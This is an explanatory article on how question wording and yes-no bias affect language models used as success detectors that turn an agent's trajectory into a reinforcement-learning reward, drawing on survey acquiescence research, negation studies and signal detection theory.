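# Question wording and yes-no bias when language models judge whether an agent succeeded

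## How does a language model's yes or no become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned higher rewards. In a board game, the rules determine the reward. An agent that shops on a website or fetches toys in a simulated house has no built-in score, so since about 2023 developers have shown a language model a record of the attempt and asked whether the agent completed the task. A model used this way is a success detector, also called a verifier or a judge. It usually answers yes or no, and a short program converts the answer into the reward.

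Survey researchers have long known that people lean somewhat towards answering "yes" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the question asserts. If a language model has a bias in either direction, part of the reward depends on how a developer phrased the question rather than on what the agent did. The bias might concern the word "yes" or the verdict "success". Much of the evidence on this comes from surveys, moral dilemmas and the judging of text, and rather less from the judging of agents.

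### From a shopping attempt to an update

Suppose someone tells a web agent to find a waterproof jacket in size M for under $100 and put it in the basket. The task is invented, but the steps that follow come from a real system. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) to use live websites.

At each step the agent receives a screenshot, the page address and a line of text about what its last action changed. It writes its reasoning and issues one or more of 13 browser commands, such as click, type or scroll. The command "done" ends the attempt and sends the agent's final answer to the user. The record of the whole attempt is called a trajectory. *Go-Browse* (2025), another web-agent project, writes it as $\tau = \{s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T\}$, where each $s$ is a state of the browser and each $a$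 is an action. It defines the reward as a function $R(g, \tau) \in \{0, 1\}$ that equals 1 if the agent achieved the goal $g$ by the end, but this definition doesn't specify how to compute $R$.

OpenWebRL first applies fixed rules to the clear cases. An attempt that runs out of steps or ends without a final answer scores 0 and never reaches the success detector. Repeatedly malformed commands score −1. If the jacket attempt passes these checks, a program builds a prompt from the original instruction, the agent's final answer, three recent screenshots, and a list of the agent's actions with the browser's feedback on each. If the agent chose size L several pages earlier, the screenshots may no longer show it, and the detector would have to identify the mistake from the list of actions.

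The prompt asks the detector, by default OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4.1, for one of two verdicts, SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS. A parser, a few lines of ordinary code, then searches the reply for these strings and returns a reward of 1 for SUCCESS or 0 for NOT SUCCESS, discarding any doubts the detector expressed before its verdict. The parser has to look for NOT SUCCESS first, because that string contains SUCCESS and it would otherwise reward every rejected attempt. A reply it can't parse also counts as 0.

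For the update, Yang and colleagues use a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task. The agent tries the jacket task five times. If the rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, attempt $i$ receives the "advantage"

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Say the detector accepts two of the five attempts. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about +1.22 and each rejected one about −0.82. Training then makes the reasoning and commands of the accepted attempts more probable and those of the rejected attempts less probable, within limits that keep any single update small. Every step of an attempt receives the same advantage, the sensible search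 and the wrong click alike. If all five attempts earn the same reward, the system throws the group away, since it offers no contrast to learn from. In a group that stays mixed, a wrong verdict reverses the direction in which training pushes the agent for that attempt.

A typical training run of this kind calls the detector about 43,200 times for roughly $545, which is less than it would cost to have people read that many trajectories.

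### Why developers ask a model

Some tasks don't need this sort of detector. Researchers have built imitation shops and forums on their own servers, where a program can check the site's data to see whether the right item is in the basket. On a live shop, the developer can't access those data, dozens of jackets may satisfy the request, and the stock changes. Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) use a model in *Weblica*, a system for training web agents on recorded and synthetic sites, because they say many web tasks are too open-ended to check with a program or by comparing text strings. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) point out in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards* that even in a simulator, where every variable is available, it is hard to write code that determines whether an agent has built a house.

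Besides using the verdict in reinforcement learning, developers use it to filter attempts, then train an agent to imitate those that pass. Yang and colleagues had a larger model attempt each task four times, kept the attempts that GPT-4.1 accepted, and selected 412 of them for their small agent's initial training. Kar and colleagues collected 51,700 attempts in a similar way. A verdict of failure can also prompt another try. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) mentions a related idea, structured reflection, in which an agent detects its own errors. The paper also describes using success-or-failure verdicts to measure how well finished agents perform. A judge's bias toward yes or no can therefore affect both the training and the score meant to show whether the training worked.

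### Two kinds of error

A detector can accept a failed attempt or reject a successful one. "Positive" here means the verdict was "success", and "true" means the verdict was right.

| | Verdict: success | Verdict: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent succeeded** | True positive | False negative: a success scored as a failure |
| **The agent failed** | False positive: a failure rewarded as a success | True negative |

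The true positive rate is the share of real successes that the detector accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of real failures that it rejects. A hypothetical example shows why both are needed. Of 100 attempts, 30 succeed, and the detector accepts 27 of these along with 14 of the 70 failures. Its true positive rate is 90%, its true negative rate is 80%, and its overall accuracy is 83%, but 14 of the 41 rewards, about a third, go to failures.

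Overall agreement does not show whether a detector leans toward "success" or "failure". Kar and colleagues found that their detector, GPT-4o, agreed with human evaluators 88% of the time, but that figure could reflect many false positives and few false negatives, or the reverse. Researchers often report balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. A detector that always answered "success" would score 50% on it, however many attempts had succeeded. Because balanced accuracy is an average, it does not show the direction of a lean either.

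### Where the format came from

Two papers from March 2023 set the pattern for turning a model's yes or no into a reward. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) wanted to let users describe the behaviour they liked in words instead of programming a reward. They gave GPT-3 a description of the task, the user's objective (as a phrase or a few examples), a text version of what the agent had just done, and a question about whether the behaviour met the objective. In one experiment, an agent called Alice bargained over books, hats and balls, and the question was whether she had bargained in a given style, such as stubbornly. The examples in the prompt were labelled "Yes" or "No", so the model replied in the same form. A parser turned "Yes" into a reward of 1 and "No" into 0, and training skipped the rare episodes that got any other reply.

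In this bargaining game, the resulting labels matched the researchers' own definition of each style about 90% of the time. In a small trial, ten users each chose a style and labelled three sample negotiations. Kwon and colleagues trained one agent with these labels and another with "Yes" and "No" swapped. On a five-point scale of how well the agent fitted the chosen style, users gave the first agent 3.72 on average and the second 1.56. The trial shows that reversing the two words changes the trained agent's behaviour. It is not evidence that the model favours either answer, because the swap deliberately changed what the examples taught.

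Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) applied the yes-or-no question to video in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They treated success detection as visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image, and named the format SuccessVQA. The model received a short clip and a question built from the template "Did the robot/agent/person successfully {task}?" One such task was placing a cactus to the left of a sofa. Human raters had marked the moment of success in each recording, and the correct answer was "yes" if the clip ended in a state of success and "no" otherwise. The format was appealing because the same form of question could be used for a simulated playroom, a robot arm that inserted and removed gears, and videos of people doing chores.

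Flamingo, the vision-language model that Du and colleagues used, did little better than chance in the playroom until they trained it further on such questions. It then reached a balanced accuracy of 83.4% on familiar playroom tasks. On unseen tasks and agents it scored 59.3%, while a detector built for the playroom fell to 49.9%, about chance. Human raters, who disagree among themselves, reach about 88%. The researchers also used the model's verdicts to filter robot demonstrations and trained robot policies on those that remained. These policies succeeded in 55% to 75% of trials, depending on the gear task. The researchers cautioned that the effects of false positives and false negatives needed thorough study before anyone used such a model as a reward.

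A reward from a vision-language model does not have to pass through a question at all. Baumli and colleagues measured how closely an image of the current scene matched a description of the goal, compared with descriptions of other goals, and paid a reward of 1 when the resulting probability exceeded a threshold. The yes-or-no question is a choice, and it has lasted. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, released in October 2026, presents a robot success detector with 27 billion parameters that works on much the same plan as SuccessVQA. It takes the task instruction, ten frames of the attempt and, where other cameras exist, their final frames. It writes no explanation. The program reads off the scores $z_1$ and $z_0$ that the model assigns to the words "true" and "false" as the next word of its reply, and converts them into a probability of success:

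$$p = \frac{e^{(z_1 + b_1)/T}}{e^{(z_0 + b_0)/T} + e^{(z_1 + b_1)/T}}.$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_0$ are small corrections for the two words, and $T$ controls how extreme the probabilities are. The attempt counts as a success if the result is above 0.5.

RoboJev reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 held-out recordings from a robot model that also appears in its training data. On 459 recordings from laboratories and robots new to its robot training, it reached 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the model Chen started from. Detectors of this type have improved since Flamingo, but they still lose much of their accuracy when the surroundings change. Chen did not measure how training on the verdicts affects a robot. He also did not test whether rewording the instruction changes the verdict, though he calls this a known failure of vision-language reward models.

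### Why people say yes

Psychologists and survey researchers call the lean towards "yes" acquiescence. Hu, Suitner and Navarrete, in *Uncovering the Role of Foreign Language on Acquiescence*, describe it as a tendency to agree with questions or to go along with the status quo. A single question cannot reveal it, because a "yes" may be sincere. Researchers usually test for it with a pair of opposite-keyed questions, which assert opposite things. For example, a random half of the respondents see the statement that Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump, and the other half see the statement that he did not. If there is no acquiescence, the share who accept the first statement should equal the share who reject the second. If more accept the first, the difference measures acquiescence. The survey methodologist Jon Krosnick put its usual size at about 10%.

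Hill and Roberts used such pairs in survey experiments published in 2023, with true and false claims about the 2016 American election. They found that acquiescence could raise the apparent number of believers in some conspiracy claims by more than 50%, because when a survey asks only whether a conspiracy happened, everyone who says "yes" out of habit counts as a believer. Across all the claims, the gap between the two wordings averaged about 15 percentage points. A repeat in August 2025 found a gap of about 12 points on the same commercial platform and only 5 on a panel with better-vetted respondents, so the effect depends heavily on who is answering and how carefully.

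That difference favours one common explanation, that respondents agree to save effort, since agreeing is the quickest way through a questionnaire. Another explanation is deference. Respondents may assume that whoever wrote the statement knows better, or think it impolite to contradict them. The 2025 repetition tested a version of the deference explanation, that well-educated respondents defer to the researchers on details they only half remember, and found little support for it.

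A third account comes from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who proposed that people briefly accept a claim in order to understand it, and that rejecting it takes an additional step. Mental load should then produce more "yes" answers, because it makes that additional step fail. Knowles and Condon reported this pattern in 1999. When people judged whether personality traits described them, they chose "It's me" more often under mental load, even though the list consisted of opposites such as extroverted and introverted. They were also slower to choose "It's not me".

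Hu and colleagues repeated the task with 413 Italian speakers, some of whom did it in English, because they reasoned that using a foreign language adds cognitive load. In all three experiments, participants took longer to reject a trait than to accept it, and the delay was greater in English. The evidence for an effect on the answers themselves is weaker. The first experiment found no significant difference between the languages. The other two found more "It's me" answers in English, although one sentence in the third experiment's results states the opposite, contradicting both the odds ratio it reports and the paper's discussion. Applying any of these accounts to language models would require separate evidence, because a model doesn't hurry through a questionnaire as a person might.

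A survey designer who suspects acquiescence can reverse half the questions. The detectors described above always ask in the same direction, so the affirmative answer ("yes", "true" or SUCCESS) means the task was completed. If the agent in the jacket example receives a reward of 1 with the wrong size in its basket, the detector may have favoured the affirmative word, or it may have been lenient, passing attempts however the question was worded. Comparing its answer with a human label would reveal the false positive but not its cause, because "yes" and "success" are the same answer in the usual prompt.

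## Are "did the agent succeed?" and "did it fail?" the same question?

In ordinary English, the success question, "Did the agent succeed?", and the failure question, "Did the agent fail?", are not exact opposites. Some attempts neither succeed nor fail, and a detector that answers "no" to both questions about one of them may be right both times. The obvious test for yes-no bias is to ask a detector both questions about the jacket attempt. If it answers "yes" to both, it seems to favour "yes", but that inference assumes the questions are exact opposites.

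### Contradictories and contraries

Two statements are contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, like "the agent succeeded" and "the agent did not succeed". They are contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false, like "the agent succeeded" and "the agent failed". *The Singular Square*, a paper on the logic of negation, illustrates the difference with colours, which can be neither black nor white, and integers, which must be either even or odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006) relates the two kinds of opposition to two laws of logic. Both kinds obey the law of non-contradiction, which means the two statements can't both be true. Only contradictories also obey the law of excluded middle, which means the two statements can't both be false.

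Let $s$ be the judge's answer to the success question and $f$ its answer to the failure question, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". If the questions are contradictories, a coherent judge's answers satisfy $s + f = 1$ on every attempt. If the questions are contraries, the answers need only satisfy $s + f \leq 1$.

OpenWebRL uses the verdicts SUCCESS and NOT SUCCESS, so the second covers every attempt that isn't a success. When a detector's only labels are "success" and "failure", neither covers an attempt in between unless the prompt defines one of them to include it.

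### A jacket in the basket

Suppose the user had asked the agent to buy the jacket. The agent finds a waterproof one in size M for $85, puts it in the basket, tells the user and stops without checking out. The answer to "did the agent succeed?" is no, because nobody has bought a jacket. A reasonable judge might also answer no to "did it fail?", since the agent did most of the work and the user could finish the order in a minute. The two answers are consistent if "fail" means something like "get nowhere useful".

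Answering "yes" to both questions is harder to defend. Both answers could be true if the agent found the jacket and failed to buy it, but the judge would then have applied a different standard to each question. A reward needs a single standard, so the two answers are still evidence of a fault, whether the judge is biased towards "yes" or changes its standard with the question.

A developer can rule out outcomes that are neither success nor failure by stating in both prompts that anything short of full completion is a failure. "Failed" then means "did not fully complete the task", so the correct answer is yes to exactly one of the two questions. For the unbought jacket, the possible pairs of answers compare as follows.

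| Success question | Failure question | No criterion stated | Anything short of full completion is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Coherent | Correct |
| No | No | Coherent | Incoherent: the second answer is wrong |
| Yes | No | Coherent, but too generous | Coherent, but both answers are wrong |
| Yes | Yes | Incoherent, unless the standard moved | Incoherent: the first answer is wrong |

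The gap affects rewards even if the detector never errs. Imagine 100 attempts, of which 30 succeed, 50 fail outright and 20 end like the jacket attempt. A coherent detector says "yes" to the success question 30 times and "yes" to the failure question 50 times. A program that pays 1 for each "yes" to the success question rewards 30 attempts. A program that pays 1 for each "no" to the failure question rewards 50. A researcher who took the questions for exact opposites would also record clashing answers on 20% of the attempts and, since all of those answers are "no", might report a lean towards "no". More generally, if $m$ is the share of attempts in the middle, the shares of "yes" answers from a coherent detector satisfy

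$$p_S + p_F = 1 - m.$$

A total below 1 is therefore ambiguous without an estimate of $m$, but a total above 1 means the detector is incoherent or applies more than one standard.

Attempts can also fall between success and failure for other reasons. The website may crash halfway through checkout, or the shop may have no jackets in size M, in which case an agent that reports this has arguably neither succeeded nor failed. The criterion settles both cases, if somewhat harshly, but it doesn't settle an attempt whose outcome the detector can't see. Three recent screenshots and a list of actions may not show whether the shop accepted the order. The detector may then answer "no" to both questions because the record confirms neither outcome, even though the order either went through or didn't. The prompt needs a second rule for such attempts, for example that an outcome missing from the record counts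 as a failure, or a third label if the developer would rather keep them separate.

### Can the middle explain real disagreements?

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, required 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman can't afford surgery for his daughter, and the proposals include "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". These two are contraries too, because someone who thinks the robbery is permissible but not required can coherently reject both.

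Four small open-weight models (downloadable models, here with 1 to 4 billion parameters) agreed with "should" proposals 24% of the time and with "should not" proposals about 23% of the time. For those answers to be coherent, more than half of the judgments would have to fall in the middle, supporting neither "should" nor "should not". Human coders went through 198 responses and found only one that called the action permissible but not required. Another 12 were uncertain and 11 refused the question, so about 12% fell in the middle. The comparison is rough because the sample spans all 16 models and over-represents negated proposals, but the middle looks far too small to explain the gap. Commercial models of Chinese origin erred the other way, agreeing with 37% of the "should" proposals and 79% of the "should not" proposals. Those rates add up to 116%, and middle positions could only explain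 a total below 100%.

Elkins and Chun scored disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, which is the same step as counting "did not fail" as a success. They treat the resulting figure as an upper bound. Hand-coding supports this, since coders rejected 39 of the 102 scored endorsements they checked. In 25 of those 39, the model's explanation opposed the action, contradicting its one-word decision, so most of the rejected responses were not middle positions.

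Forcing a model to choose between two answers hides some of this, but adding a third label may not fix it. Elkins and Chun asked GPT-4o-mini to classify the responses using the same five labels as the human coders. It matched the humans well on clear support and clear opposition but never chose the labels for abstaining.

### Ways to reverse a question

Replacing "succeed" with an antonym, as in "Did the agent fail?", keeps the question short and natural, but the two words are often contraries, meaning the
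correct answer to both questions can be "no". Researchers have used pairs such as "provide" and "avoid" with models that judge text, and those pairs should be checked for the same problem.

Putting "not" inside the statement gives "Is it true that the agent did not succeed?" Logically, the negated statement is the contradictory of the original, but people tend to hear a plain denial as something stronger. Horn (2015) explains this tendency in *On the contrary* through an unspoken premise. A listener assumes that the agent either succeeded or failed, so on learning that it didn't succeed, they conclude that it failed. Someone who hears "did not succeed" as "failed outright" may therefore reject both the original statement and its negation in the case of the unbought jacket. Horn writes about human language, so whether a detector makes the same inference would need a separate test.

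"Is it false that the agent succeeded?" negates the whole original statement. This wording leaves the least room for in-between cases, but it is stilted.

The negative question, "Didn't the agent succeed?", is the worst choice for a test. "Yes" can mean "yes, it did" or "yes, that's right, it didn't". A person would usually add a few words to clarify, but a parser that reads only the "yes" would miss them. The wording also suggests that the questioner expects success, which encourages agreement. "Did the agent not succeed?" has the same ambiguity.

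### What the wording does to a model's accuracy

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, compared several of these forms on 29 language models, using a benchmark of 14,320 prompts. Each item was a small deduction. For example, given that Savir must be at the party, a model had to say whether it is true that Savir will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes", or "no" if the question begins "Is it false that". In other items the conclusion doesn't follow, as when the premise says only that Savir might be there, and the correct answers swap. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could and read only the start of each reply.

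| Affirmative question | Accuracy | Negated question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true that…? | 71.0% | Is it false that…? | 58.4% |
| Is it probable that…? | 71.4% | Is it not probable that…? | 56.5% |
| Is it correct that…? | 69.9% | Is it incorrect that…? | 56.0% |
| Is it valid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | Is it invalid to conclude that…? | 48.8% |
| Does it follow that…? | 67.7% | Does it not follow that…? | 29.2% |

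Scores hardly changed between affirmative wordings but fell by 13 to 38 percentage points when the question was reversed. Part of that drop may come from a bias towards "yes" rather than from difficulty with negation. Ten of the thirteen inference patterns are valid, so "yes" is correct for most of the affirmative questions and "no" for most of the negated ones. A model that favoured "yes" would do worse on the negated set even if it understood every question. Giving valid and invalid patterns equal weight removes this imbalance, and 26 of the 29 models still do worse on the negated questions.

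Accuracy on "Does it not follow that…?" was 29.2%, far below chance, so the models were mostly giving the opposite of the expected answer. To find out why, Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?", and "invalid" with "not valid". Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with the separate "not". The accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

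Hasan and colleagues suggest that the ambiguous form confuses the models, but the models may be interpreting the question differently from the answer key. A fluent speaker would say "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir will probably be there?" to mean "yes, it is correct". If "yes" had that meaning throughout, about 82% of Sonnet's answers would be right, and the answer key would be wrong. This explanation doesn't cover everything, since "Is it not probable that…?" invites agreement in much the same way, yet accuracy there stayed close to that of the unambiguous forms. Still, a developer who tested a detector with "Didn't the agent succeed?" would learn little from a changed answer.

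Hasan and colleagues measured each model's accuracy separately on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", then took the lower figure. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0 on this measure, and random guessing scores 0.5. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5, and even on affirmative questions alone, only 10 did. When no question contained a negation, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, accepted 99.7% of the valid conclusions but rejected only 3.0% of the invalid ones. Testing a detector on known failures would reveal a bias that strong without any reversed questions, but it wouldn't reveal the cause.

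### Repeating the original answer

With a yes-or-no question, it is hard to tell whether a model overlooked a "not" or took the question as rhetorical. An open question avoids the second possibility. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026, released in October), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid is an acceptable answer. They made 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing test sets, some with images. Eight models answered the two versions separately.

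When a model had answered a question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version in 37.4% to 71.1% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in 39.7% of cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 52.0%. Models repeated their original answers more often when they were more confident in them, although a model that is confident Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to avoid that answer when asked for a city that is not the capital.

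The "not" did affect the models, but too weakly to displace a well-supported answer. Inside Google's Gemma 3 12B, Yoon and colleagues found a component that draws on the words pointing to the original answer, such as "Spain". The component's attention to those words dropped from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it repeated the original one. Training the model to make a larger correction raised the share of changed answers from 46.9% to 85.0% on the five test sets that the training hadn't used.

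These questions are odd, and the validation instructions didn't require them to sound natural, so a model might sometimes treat the "not" as a mistake. During validation, Yoon and colleagues discarded 17% of the pairs, mostly because the negation changed more of the meaning than it should, and "never" accounted for 84% of the failures of that kind. For example, if the original task was only to put a jacket in the basket, and the agent did so but later removed it by accident, the answer to "Did the agent never succeed?" is no. "Never" covers every moment of the trajectory, while the reward depends on how the attempt ended.

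A detector that handled "not" this poorly would give the same answer to "Is it true that the agent succeeded?" and "Is it true that the agent did not succeed?" It would say "yes" to both after a success and "no" to both after a failure. A detector with a strong bias towards "yes" would say "yes" to both questions in either case. Neither negation study tested models that judge agents, so the studies don't show how often either pattern occurs in success detectors.

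### When a disagreement counts as a wording effect

A researcher can blame clashing answers on the wording only if every attempt calls for exactly one "yes" across the two questions. Both prompts must therefore state what full completion requires and how to answer when the record doesn't show the outcome. To check the prompts, the researcher can ask people both questions about a few awkward attempts. If careful readers answer "no" to both questions about the same attempt, the prompts need revision.

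The reversal must also be the only difference between the prompts. Elkins and Chun's highest figure, 100% apparent endorsement among the small open-weight models, came from proposals of the form "They should not reach the goal if it means they must take the action". That sentence adds a goal and a condition as well as the "not", so Elkins and Chun don't attribute the result to negation. When a model judges an agent, both prompts must use the same trajectory and standard, and refer to the same point in time.

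Each possible answer needs a single meaning, which rules out negative questions unless the detector has to state its verdict in full ("the agent completed the task") instead of replying "yes".

The remaining alternative explanation for inconsistent answers is chance, because a model that samples its replies can answer the same question differently each time. Elkins and Chun put each proposal to each model 30 times and compared the shifts with a simulation in which phrasing had no effect. All 16 models shifted more than the simulation did. A test of success detectors needs the same kind of baseline, and only disagreement beyond it counts as a wording effect. If a developer can't word the two questions so that exactly one has "yes" as its correct answer, "yes" to both is still evidence of a fault, but "no" to both may be correct, so someone has to look at the attempt.

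## How can a lean towards "yes" be told apart from a lean towards "success"?

A developer can tell the two apart by asking the detector both "did the agent succeed?" and "did the agent fail?" about each trajectory, in separate calls so that one answer can't influence the other. The questions need to be worded so that for every trajectory the correct answer to exactly one of them is "yes". A lean towards "yes" then pushes the verdict towards success on the first question and towards failure on the second, while leniency pushes it towards success on both.

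### Four cells and two scores

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on models that judge text. For example, they asked whether a passage was toxic and, separately, whether it was non-toxic. With agents, the answers to the two opposite questions put each trajectory into one of four cells.

| | Failure question: "yes" | Failure question: "no" |
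|---|---|---|
| **Success question: "yes"** | $p_{11}$: contradiction | $p_{10}$: success both times |
| **Success question: "no"** | $p_{01}$: failure both times | $p_{00}$: contradiction |

Each $p$ is a share of the trajectories. Hwang and colleagues leave out any item for which a reply is missing or unreadable, so the four shares add up to 1. The inconsistency rate is the share of contradictions:

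$$I = p_{11} + p_{00}.$$

For the acquiescence score, they start from the share of "yes" answers to each question, which is $p_{10} + p_{11}$ for the success question and $p_{01} + p_{11}$ for the failure question. The average of the two is

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_{10} + p_{01}) + p_{11}.$$

A judge that never contradicts itself says "yes" exactly once per trajectory, so its $A$ is one half. Subtracting one half, and replacing $p_{10} + p_{01}$ with $1 - p_{11} - p_{00}$, gives the score:

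$$A - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p_{11} - p_{00}}{2}.$$

The score leaves out consistent answers and compares only the two kinds of contradiction, "yes" twice and "no" twice, which can cancel out. A judge that says "yes" twice on 10% of trajectories and "no" twice on another 10% scores 0 while contradicting itself on 20% of them. In an extreme case from Hwang and colleagues' results, Meta's small Llama 3.2 1B had an average inconsistency rate of 66% but a score of only +0.19 percentage points. That score pools four judging tasks, so a lean towards "yes" on one task may also have offset a lean towards "no" on another.

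A large score can't occur with a low inconsistency rate, because the score is never larger than half the rate. A score of +10 points, for example, requires an inconsistency rate of at least 20%. A near-zero score is reassuring only if the inconsistency rate is also low.

### Two judges that look the same under the usual prompt

Take 100 invented trajectories, of which 40 are real successes, and two invented judges.

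The yes-leaning judge says "yes" to 95% of true propositions and 40% of false ones. Under the success question, it says "yes" to 38 of the 40 successes and 24 of the 60 failures, so it reports 62 successes. Under the failure question, the proposition is that the agent failed, so the judge says "yes" to 57 of the 60 failures and 16 of the 40 successes. It therefore reports the other 27 trajectories as successes. Over both questions, it says "yes" 135 times out of 200, or 67.5%, for an acquiescence score of +17.5 points.

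The lenient judge accepts 95% of successes and 40% of failures with either question. It reports 62 successes under the success question. Under the failure question, it answers "yes, it failed" for the other 38, so it again reports 62 successes. In total, it answers "yes" 100 times out of 200, and its score is 0.

| | Yes-leaning judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Successes reported, success question | 62 | 62 |
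| Successes reported, failure question | 27 | 62 |
| Acquiescence score | +17.5 points | 0 |
| Real successes accepted, average of both questions | 77.5% | 95% |
| Real failures accepted, average of both questions | 22.5% | 40% |

Under the success question, each judge makes 24 false positives and 2 false negatives. Only the failure question separates them.

However, the paired questions can't reveal leniency without labels. A perfect judge would report 40 successes under both questions and so score 0, the same score as the lenient judge. The last two rows of the table, which use labels, show the difference. Averaged over both questions, the lenient judge passes 40% of failures and rejects only 5% of successes. The yes-leaning judge errs on 22.5% of each, so it favours neither verdict once the wording effect cancels out.

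The acquiescence score doesn't depend on how many agents succeeded, because every trajectory supplies one true and one false proposition. If a judge says "yes" to a share $t$ of the true propositions and a share $f$ of the false ones, its score is $(t + f - 1)/2$. A developer can therefore compare scores from early in training, when most attempts fail, with later scores, although $t$ and $f$ may change as the attempts become harder to judge.

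Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, make the same separation for moral judgments, where they ask whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. In the terms used here, let $q_S$ and $q_F$ be the shares of "success" verdicts under the success and failure questions. Their two quantities are

$$s = \frac{q_S + q_F}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{q_S - q_F}{2}.$$

They call $s$ the judgment and $b$ the keying bias, which equals the acquiescence score. The lenient judge has $s = 62\%$. The yes-leaning judge isn't lenient, but its $s$ of 44.5% is still above the true 40% because it makes errors at the same rate on successes and failures, and there are more failures. A high $s$ is therefore weak evidence of leniency, and the separate error rates on successes and failures are a better guide.

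### One scale of evidence, two thresholds

Signal detection theory, a psychological model of yes-or-no decisions, describes the same contrast as a difference in thresholds. Suppose each trajectory gives the judge some amount of evidence, $x$, that the agent succeeded. Real successes tend to have a higher $x$ than failures, but the two ranges overlap. The judge reports success when $x$ is above a threshold.

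If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, the rates of 95% and 40% imply that the centres of the curves are about 1.9 standard deviations apart and that the threshold is 0.7 standard deviations below the midpoint between them. The lenient judge uses this threshold for both questions. The yes-leaning judge needs little evidence to answer "yes" to either question. It answers "yes, it succeeded" when $x$ is above −0.7 and "yes, it failed" when $x$ is below +0.7, so its threshold for a verdict of success moves from −0.7 to +0.7 when the question changes. About 35 of the 100 trajectories lie between the two thresholds, and for these the yes-leaning judge answers "yes" to both questions.

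Psychologists calculate the position of the threshold from the hit rate $H$ (the share of true cases that get a "yes") and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$c = -\frac{\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)}{2},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. *Evaluating the relative predictive validity of measures of self-referential processing*, a study of depressive symptoms, uses this measure for memory tests and reads a value below zero as a lean towards "yes". For a success detector that reading is only half right. Under the success question, both invented judges have $c = -0.7$, and only one of them leans towards "yes".

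With a threshold for a "success" verdict under each question, $c_S$ and $c_F$, the two leans come apart:

$$\text{lean towards "yes"} = \frac{c_F - c_S}{2}, \qquad \text{leniency} = -\frac{c_S + c_F}{2}.$$

The two leans can also cancel out under one wording of the question. A judge with a leniency of 0.7 and an equally strong lean towards "no" would have its threshold at the midpoint under the success question, and would report about 43 successes where there are 40. Under the failure question, its threshold would fall to −1.4 and it would report about 80. A developer who checked only the usual prompt would conclude that this judge had no bias.

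All this assumes that the failure question moves the threshold without making the trajectory harder to judge, which needs checking. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, acts as a moving threshold, using 168,000 trials in which three language models had to tell true from false. Changing the temperature moved the threshold but also changed how well the models discriminated. Reversing a question could also do both, especially since Hasan and colleagues found that models handle negated questions less accurately. If the assumption holds, the distance between the two curves, $\Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$, should be about the same under both questions. If the distance shrinks under the failure question, the question itself is harder for the detector.

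### What one reversed question leaves mixed together

A score of +17.5 points shows that the judge favours "yes", but not why. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that when a prompt ends in "Answer only with yes or no", "yes" is at once a particular word, the option printed first, and the answer that affirms whatever the question asks about. Any of the three could attract a model, and reversing the question once gives a single number that combines them.

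Huang uses twenty moral dilemmas on subjects such as sacrificing someone for the greater good, redistribution and assisted dying. None involves judging an agent. In each, one course of action breaks a moral rule for a better overall result. The model reads the story and answers either "Do you approve…?" or "Do you oppose…?" about that action, with the rest of the prompt unchanged.

To separate position from the rest, Huang also reverses the printed order, so that half the prompts say "no or yes". Let $d$ be the share of "yes" answers to the "approve" question plus the share to the "oppose" question, minus 1, which is twice the acquiescence score. With $d_{yf}$ for prompts that print "yes" first and $d_{nf}$ for prompts that print "no" first,

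$$d_{yf} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} - d_{nf})}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}(d_{yf} + d_{nf})}_{\text{word}}.$$

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the value furthest from zero in the study, −0.91 with "yes" printed first. It answered "no, I don't approve" and "no, I don't oppose" to nearly everything. Printing "no" first moved the value to about −0.48, so −0.21 of the original −0.91 comes from the order of the options and −0.70 from the words themselves.

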